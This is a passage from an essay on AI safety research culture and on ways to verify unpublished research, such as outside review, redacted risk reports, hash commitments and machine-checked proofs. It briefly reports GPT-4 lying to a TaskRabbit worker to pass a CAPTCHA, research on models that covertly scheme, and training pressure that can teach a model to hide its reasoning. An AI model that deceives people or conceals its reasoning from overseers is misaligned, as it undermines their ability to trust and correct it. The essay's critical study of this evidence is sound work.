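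Forum users have a good defence of their habits, though. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in AI. Peer review in machine learning is also in poor shape. Overworked reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has publicly condemned.

One commenter on Krueger's post, who had left neuroscience for LessWrong, said that experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss forum posts where everyone can learn from the argument. Another, who worked on neuroscience and alignment, was confident that many more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on journal papers. When he read a published paper closely, its author sometimes told him that he might be the first to do so, apart from collaborators and referees. He thought that writing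 conference papers could reduce some alignment researchers' other useful work by half or more.

These are good reasons to skip peer review, but weaker reasons not to write a paper at all. Academics in machine learning also post preprints, and Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, said most people have seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. So academics can't be objecting to speed alone. A preprint takes more work than a forum post because its author has to define terms, cite earlier work and separate the main claim from everything else. That work provides most of what an outsider needs.

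David Manheim, who publishes in both places, recommended starting with preprints for this reason. He had turned alignment ideas into two preprints, including one with Issa Rice on highly reliable agent design, and both took a lot of rewriting. He thought researchers could very easily believe they were making progress when a reviewer would quickly have shown that they were repeating work they had never heard of.

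### Unfamiliar vocabulary

Many academics don't know the field's basic terms. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The figures below are for academics who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Academics unfamiliar with it |
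|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (AIs with different goals tending to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 80% |
| Logistic regression | 0% |
| Markov random fields, a specialised topic in machine learning | 44% |

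The last of the safety concepts comes from Yudkowsky, and the safety literature often treats instrumental convergence as common knowledge. A reader who has to look up both before starting on the argument may well stop reading. The safety researchers in the sample, in turn, knew the more difficult machine learning concepts less well than other respondents did, though there were at most about ten safety researchers.

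Field suspects that some academics doubt the dangers of AI mainly because they haven't read about them. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to study it. Most of the safety researchers surveyed came from an AI safety fellowship, where people are likely both to know the terms and to worry about the risk.

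Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a news story that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages clearly changed participants' views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but it suggests that explaining the vocabulary wouldn't quickly win over a sceptical department. The style may also matter. Field reports that Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI experts about these risks in 2022, found that they preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to anything philosophical.

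Academic writing can be just as hard for alignment researchers to read. When someone posted on LessWrong the opening of *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of the community, a commenter complained about the large blocks of text and couldn't find the main point.

### Funding, hiring and friendship

That study, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads about existential risk, gets a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Every step is reasonable, but the student could take them all without meeting an informed person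 who disagrees.

Money and personal ties strengthen the impression. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Ford cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of how close the connections can be. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from the leading AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, was one of the advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

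Ford's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. But an academic who sees that the researchers, their funders and the companies they test all know each other may doubt that anyone will publish a harsh review. Outsiders also have a harder time getting in. Alex Altair, who had been recruiting for a small research team, told Ford it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

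Such a community can also miss existing work. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing known methods because they didn't engage with academic venues. Kwa's team had a similar problem, but its members were also keeping their ideas private.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government safety body, is the most detailed criticism of this kind. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and hoped for a great discovery. They gave great weight to anecdotes, such as the chimp Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often apt combinations would turn up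 by chance.

The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimp called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same risks in research on scheming. A small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers, and its members belong to a close-knit community that already expected powerful AI soon. None of the main studies had gone through formal peer review, as far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell. Some had poor controls. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, but a model that was only following instructions would do the same.

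The academic critics also praise the field's high standards for releasing data and code. That openness made much of their criticism possible, so a field can be socially closed even when its evidence is open. They could say less about the well-known story in which GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker to get past a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested using the site and did the browsing for the model. Because the prompts and transcript aren't public, outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

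Terrace's history suggests that complete records matter more than whether the person studying them is independent. He had been an enthusiast and had hoped that Nim would interpret for him among wild chimps. MIRI's staff could in principle have examined their own private work as strictly, but Terrace also published what he found, so other researchers could learn from it.

Ford acknowledges that academics also have friends, spouses and shared funders. One reader who replied to Transformer said they would be surprised if a fair comparison showed academia to be less insular. Another argued that every fast-moving field is insular and has to be. Neither offered a measure of insularity, and a good one is hard to think of.

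### What companies allow their staff to publish

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that there was still room for research with no commercial use even as the business grew. But from around 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned their work into products, they restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Ford anonymously, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Researchers therefore avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. A former OpenAI researcher also told Ford that claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides.

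Review of this kind can mislead outsiders more than MIRI's silence did, because that silence didn't shift their opinions far in either direction. Suppose a company does 20 safety studies, of which 10 are reassuring and 10 are worrying. If it approves 90% of the reassuring ones and 30% of the worrying ones for publication, outsiders see nine reassuring studies and three worrying ones. They would conclude that 75% of the results were reassuring, when the true figure is 50%. These numbers are made up, but an academic who suspects something similar has good reason to discount even an excellent company paper.

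Companies also control access to the best models. Krueger told Ford that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study them, although some company employees reported having little more access than academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

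The interviewees gave mostly commercial reasons. Not wanting to help competitors came up in twelve interviews, and the need to save scarce computing power for the company's own research came up in ten. Only six mentioned worry that others would copy or misuse the technology. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to be interviewed may not be typical.

Some critics think academic computer science has a similar problem. The editors of the journal issue that included Ahmed's study argued that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what mainstream computer science publications can say, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Critics who believe this won't be reassured when safety researchers start publishing at machine learning conferences.

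### How much the 2018 policy contributed

No study isolates the effect of nondisclosure on academics' views of the field. In the published surveys and interviews, researchers don't seem to have asked about MIRI's policy or compared academics who knew about it with those who didn't. The remaining evidence concerns timing and what critics complain about.

MIRI already had a bad reputation among academics when it was still publishing openly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI had often communicated in ways that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and that others were reluctant to work on the problem in case people associated them with MIRI. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and, apart from one recent recruit, very little practical experience of machine learning. A commenter under Krueger's post blamed Yudkowsky's "grudge against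 academia" for a habit that had spread well beyond his own organisation.

Other groups also kept publishing after 2018, so academics still had plenty of alignment research to read. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) draws on many of these later papers, including one from 2022 on how to recognise an agent, a topic close to MIRI's own. Ramana Kumar co-wrote that paper, and he and Benya Fallenstein had earlier written the best-received paper in the 2016 review.

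The complaints are mostly about things other than secrecy. To write the statements for his survey, Field went through 42 of Gates's interviews and picked out the most common objections to AI safety. These included the claims that human-level AI is too far away to worry about and that people can always switch it off, but none was about secrecy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gates presented arguments for the risk and asked for responses, so interviewees had no particular reason to bring up a nonprofit's publication rules. Ford didn't mention the nondisclosure policy either, although her history of alignment research starts with MIRI.

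Many researchers worry more about other things. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risk first. Some critics are dissatisfied even with peer-reviewed work. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 such papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims".

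Academic interest has since grown considerably. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016, although the two defined safety differently. Saphra now calls the field a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A reader of Transformer claimed that most MATS participants publish at a main conference, and another thought Ford's criticism was a few years out of date. More than 300 researchers attended an alignment workshop just before NeurIPS in December 2025, according to FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

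This growth doesn't prove that the policy was harmless, since ChatGPT made the subject hard to ignore and interest might have grown faster if MIRI had been more open. But most of these academics evidently took alignment seriously without needing to see MIRI's private work.

The policy therefore probably explains only a small part of the field's reputation. It could have done more damage indirectly. MIRI was one of the field's best-known organisations, so its announcement would have confirmed what suspicious academics already believed. The announcement also came just as the work on self-trusting programs and logical induction had begun to impress a few well-qualified outsiders, and MIRI stopped showing them most of its new work. Conjecture and Soares's later team gave sceptics further examples when they kept secrets of their own.

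General surveys probably would not detect this damage. Open Philanthropy's reviewer thought that about twenty people were ready for a project like Fallenstein and Kumar's. If the policy put off five of them, MIRI would lose about a quarter of the people best able to find its mistakes, but the results of a survey of thousands of machine learning researchers would look the same.

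## Ways to check research that stays private

A group can keep its research private and still let outsiders check some things about it. Depending on the method, outsiders may learn that the work exists, when it was written, whether it is good, or whether the reasons for keeping it private are sound. No method covers all of these, and the ones that take the least effort reveal the least about quality.

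### Confidential review by outside experts

The most direct method is to let competent outsiders read the work and publish their verdict but not the content. Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano did much the same for logical induction in 2016. AI companies now use METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, in this way. Anthropic, for example, publishes "risk reports" on how dangerous its models are, and METR reads the private versions.

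A reviewer's approval means little if they approve of everything, but METR has published a critical verdict. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

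Reviewers also need to know whether they have seen everything. For an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions in writing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

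The choice of reviewers matters as much as their access. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company chooses the reviewers, but a trust that helps oversee the company must approve them. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it. These rules would be sensible for a group like MIRI too, but hard to follow in a small field. If only about twenty people can judge the work, several of them will probably know the researchers or have worked with them, as Christiano had. Letting the group pick one reviewer and a known sceptic pick another would partly solve this.

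Independence also depends on the terms of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, but outsiders might never have heard of a review that it vetoed. METR had better terms for a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year, because the companies couldn't block the final report. However, any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR, a nonprofit, admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it needs good relationships with these companies and that this affected its judgement. It contested relatively few cuts, and it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't very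 relevant.

### Donors who have read the work

Larks suggested that large donors read the secret research and, if they thought it was worth supporting, give it a seal of approval for small donors. He added that if MIRI was already doing this, it hadn't told him.

Donors have a reason to read carefully because they are about to risk their own money. But a large donor may be backing a long shot, as Open Philanthropy was with MIRI in 2017, and small donors can't tell this from the size of the grant. A donor who has already given also has a reason not to notice if the money was wasted.

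The donor would solve much of this by publishing a short statement of how long they spent reading, whether they understood the work and how likely they thought it was to succeed. The committee that set Open Philanthropy's later grants to MIRI was the closest MIRI came to Larks's arrangement, but Open Philanthropy published no such statement.

Larks considered two other remedies. People of impeccable morals could do the secret research, as long as donors understood and trusted their moral code, but he didn't think MIRI or many other organisations qualified. Donors could also hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Anthropic relies on something similar, since many of its staff can read the uncut risk reports and object if the public version leaves out too much. Relying on employees is better for catching misconduct than bad research, because employees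 who believe in a mistaken idea see nothing to report. It would also have worked badly at MIRI in Jessica Taylor's time, when many researchers knew almost nothing about their colleagues' secret projects.

### Redacted reports

A group can also publish most of a document and let an outsider judge what it removed, as Anthropic did with its sabotage report in October 2025. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered what kinds of information Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, and whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's. METR also considered whether the cuts affected any of its disagreements with the report.

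METR found Anthropic's cuts fairly small and "justified on balance". They covered matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest was complete. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also described in general terms some missing evidence that METR considered important. Readers still had to take some of this on trust, and so did METR, which couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into training the newer model.

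The method worked less well a year later. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is close to MIRI's reason for withholding research. But METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

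An outsider who reads both the public and private versions may also notice a difference in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it estimated a figure just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. The public text did not show how unsure Anthropic was. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling crosses a threshold for automated research if AI is plausibly a large part of the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

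In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about audits too soon. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could check, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. Accountants can check a company's books in private because people broadly agree on what the books should contain. There was no such agreement about MIRI's theory in 2016, and outsiders could follow the reviewers' disagreement only because the papers and many of the reviews were public.

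### Dated commitments

A group can prove that it had written a text by a certain date without showing the text to anyone. To do this, it needs a hash function such as SHA-256, a public procedure that turns any text into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but a tiny change to the text gives a very different one. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

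Suppose that in January 2019 a group writes a document $D$ that reads "We expect to have a working alternative to gradient descent by the end of 2020." It adds a random string $r$ to the end and publishes

$$h=\text{SHA-256}(D\,\|\,r),$$

where $\|$ means joining two texts together. In 2021 it releases $D$ and $r$. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with $h$. If they match, the group had written that sentence by January 2019 and hasn't changed it since. The random string prevents guessing. Without it, a curious reader could hash a few likely sentences, such as the same one with a different year, and see which matched.

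A hash isn't evidence of quality, because a group can publish one for a worthless document just as easily. Hashes can also mislead if the group reveals only some of the documents behind them. If a group commits to ten unrelated predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. The group could reveal that one and say nothing about the others. To prevent this, it would have to list all its commitments in advance and eventually reveal every one.

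Anthropic keeps a public list of this kind for flaws that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it contained 7,349 hashes. Anthropic adds some details to an entry after telling the software's maintainers about the flaw, and more when their time to respond runs out. The hashes of withdrawn entries stay on the list. But the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash, so an outsider who doubts them would need an independently saved copy of the list.

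The hashes serve as dated commitments, but they also can't show that the flaws are real. To check that, Anthropic uses confidential review by six outside security firms, which had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, or 94.2%.

### Predictions that outsiders can score

MIRI used to predict how much progress it would make in each area of research and then score itself. This tests researchers' judgement about their own work, which is useful to a donor who can't assess the work directly. But researchers can easily make such a record look better than it was, even by accident.

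MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* contains a good example, which MIRI itself pointed out. In 2016 it predicted a score of 1 for work on how an agent can trust a more capable successor, and awarded a 4. It predicted 3 for two other areas, which scored 1 and 2. MIRI later combined all three areas into "robust delegation". Because it scores an area mainly by its most important results, the combined prediction for 2016 became 3 and the combined score 4, which replaced errors of three, two and one points with a single error of one point.

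MIRI also graded itself and left out research that it didn't expect to make public soon. It could have avoided both problems, for example by having an outsider bound to secrecy do the grading. It could also have predicted something everyone can observe, such as whether it would release a certain result by a certain date. A group that considers even the prediction too revealing can publish a hash of it first and the text later.

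Outsiders would need a lot of predictions to distinguish good judgement from luck. Suppose a group gives each of five independent projects a 20% chance of success, and exactly one succeeds. That matches the forecast perfectly. It would happen about 41% of the time if the group was right, but also 26% of the time if the true chance was 40% each, and 20% of the time if it was 5%.

### Fixed terms and accounts of failure

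At MIRI, a result stayed private until someone acted to release it. A group could instead release each result after a set term, say three years, unless someone renews the secrecy. Outsiders would learn nothing during the term, but they would know when to expect a release. The group would also have to reconsider its old results.

If a group publishes its private results by default unless it renews their secrecy, carelessness would lead to publication, which is worse than continued secrecy if a result is dangerous. Someone should therefore check each result briefly before release. A group could also renew everything forever, so it should report how many results it has renewed and ask someone outside the project to approve each renewal. If it released 30 of its 40 oldest results, outsiders could judge whether those 30 were any good and whether keeping them private had been reasonable. They would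 learn less about the other ten, since the group presumably had some reason to treat them differently.

A group can publish an account of a failed project sooner, since failed ideas are less likely to be dangerous. Thomas Kwa's account of the team that Nate Soares mentored is a good example to follow. Kwa described how the team worked, what a critic had told it and why he thought it had failed, without revealing Soares's private models. Although the account is one member's view, other researchers can learn more from it than from MIRI's announcement that its main project had "largely failed". An even better account would include what the team had expected to achieve, by when, and what made it give up.

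### Checkable results from private methods

Sometimes a group can publish a result that anyone can check and hide only how it found it. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all possible inputs. In PSI's example,

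$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_4+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3,$$

bit 4 has an influence of $0.5^2=0.25$, and no other bit has an influence above 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the polynomial's variance and $d$ its degree, however many bits there are. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

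According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system found a complete proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. PSI kept the system private but published the proof, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he believed the proof before he understood it, because it had passed Lean's checks and human experts had gone through it. Such checks matter because a proof can look clear and approachable but be wrong, as happened with an earlier 19-page proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein that Aaronson had welcomed in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

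Lean's checks establish that the theorem is true, as long as the formal version means the same as the original conjecture, which people have to confirm by reading the formal version. Outsiders learn much less about the private method. Aaronson didn't know how much PSI's system had contributed beyond the model itself, and outsiders can't tell how many attempts at other problems failed.

Outsiders can occasionally check even a result that stays hidden. In March 2026 Google announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind many cryptocurrencies while being smaller than people had thought necessary, but it didn't publish the design of the calculation. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that Google instead offered a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to convince people that a statement is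 true without giving them any other information. Here the statement was roughly that Google had a working design of a certain size.

Such a proof is only as reliable as the software that produces and checks it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used bugs in Google's code to forge a proof that it had a much better design. Google fixed the bugs, and its own claims still held. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that outsiders had reproduced and improved Google's secret design within two months.

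These checks work only if researchers can state the result without revealing the part meant to stay secret. Aaronson and Ambainis had stated their question publicly years before, and other researchers already agreed that it was important. Conceptual alignment research rarely starts from such a question. The most valuable part of logical induction was its definition of a good reasoner, and nobody could have stated the theorem without revealing that definition. Lean could check a proof that such reasoners exist, but not whether they are the right thing to study.

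The same goes for one of the questions behind MIRI's later projects, whether there is a watertight way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. To state a theorem about this, MIRI would first have to define optimisation, and a good definition might be what it wanted to hide. The tiling agents problem was an exception, because MIRI had already described it in public. When Soares said in 2018 that he had solved the original version, a published proof would have settled whether he had.

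### What could have worked for MIRI's 2017 projects

Confidential review would probably have told outsiders the most about the projects that MIRI began in 2017. Late 2019 would have been a good time for it, because Soares had reported slower progress than expected and MIRI was planning to hire around ten more people. Two or three reviewers could have read the theory and the code and told donors whether they saw the "steady progress" he described. They could also have said whether they agreed that publishing would be dangerous, which nobody could judge without access. A year later, they might have had a view on whether the theory or the execution was at fault.

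MIRI could have afforded such a review. METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If we guess that one person costs $300,000 a year, a review of the same size would have cost about $160,000, or roughly 3% of MIRI's 2019 budget. MIRI's researchers would also have had to spend time explaining their ideas, and Soares thought explaining early work was slow and distracting.

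The risk of leaks is a more serious objection. Reviewers who promise not to repeat an idea will still remember it, and it may influence their own work for years. Dario Amodei, one of the four advisers who helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI in 2016, now runs Anthropic. MIRI could have reduced this risk by choosing reviewers who were unlikely to build AI systems themselves, such as mathematicians and programming language specialists, but these reviewers would have been less able to judge whether the work mattered for AI safety.

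Dated predictions would have taken almost no effort. When Soares hoped in 2019 for exciting results "reasonably soon", he could have given a date and a probability and published the hash of a paragraph describing the results he had in mind. MIRI could later have reported whether it had achieved those results, and let one trusted outsider compare the paragraph with the work. Hashing the research itself would have been just as easy but much less useful, because it could have shown that MIRI had an idea first, and MIRI was not competing for credit.

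With a three-year term, the earliest code would have come up for release in 2020, the year MIRI's leaders lost confidence in the project. They might have renewed the secrecy, since they still had some hope for the theory. If they hadn't, they could have posted the code within a few days, but outsiders could have done little with it without an explanation, which might have taken months to write.

MIRI could have written an account like Kwa's of the failure in perhaps a few weeks. It would have needed to cover only what the team had expected, which general approaches it had tried and which of them got stuck, without any code or definitions. MIRI could still write one, although some of the researchers left soon after the project failed, and the rest will remember less of it each year.
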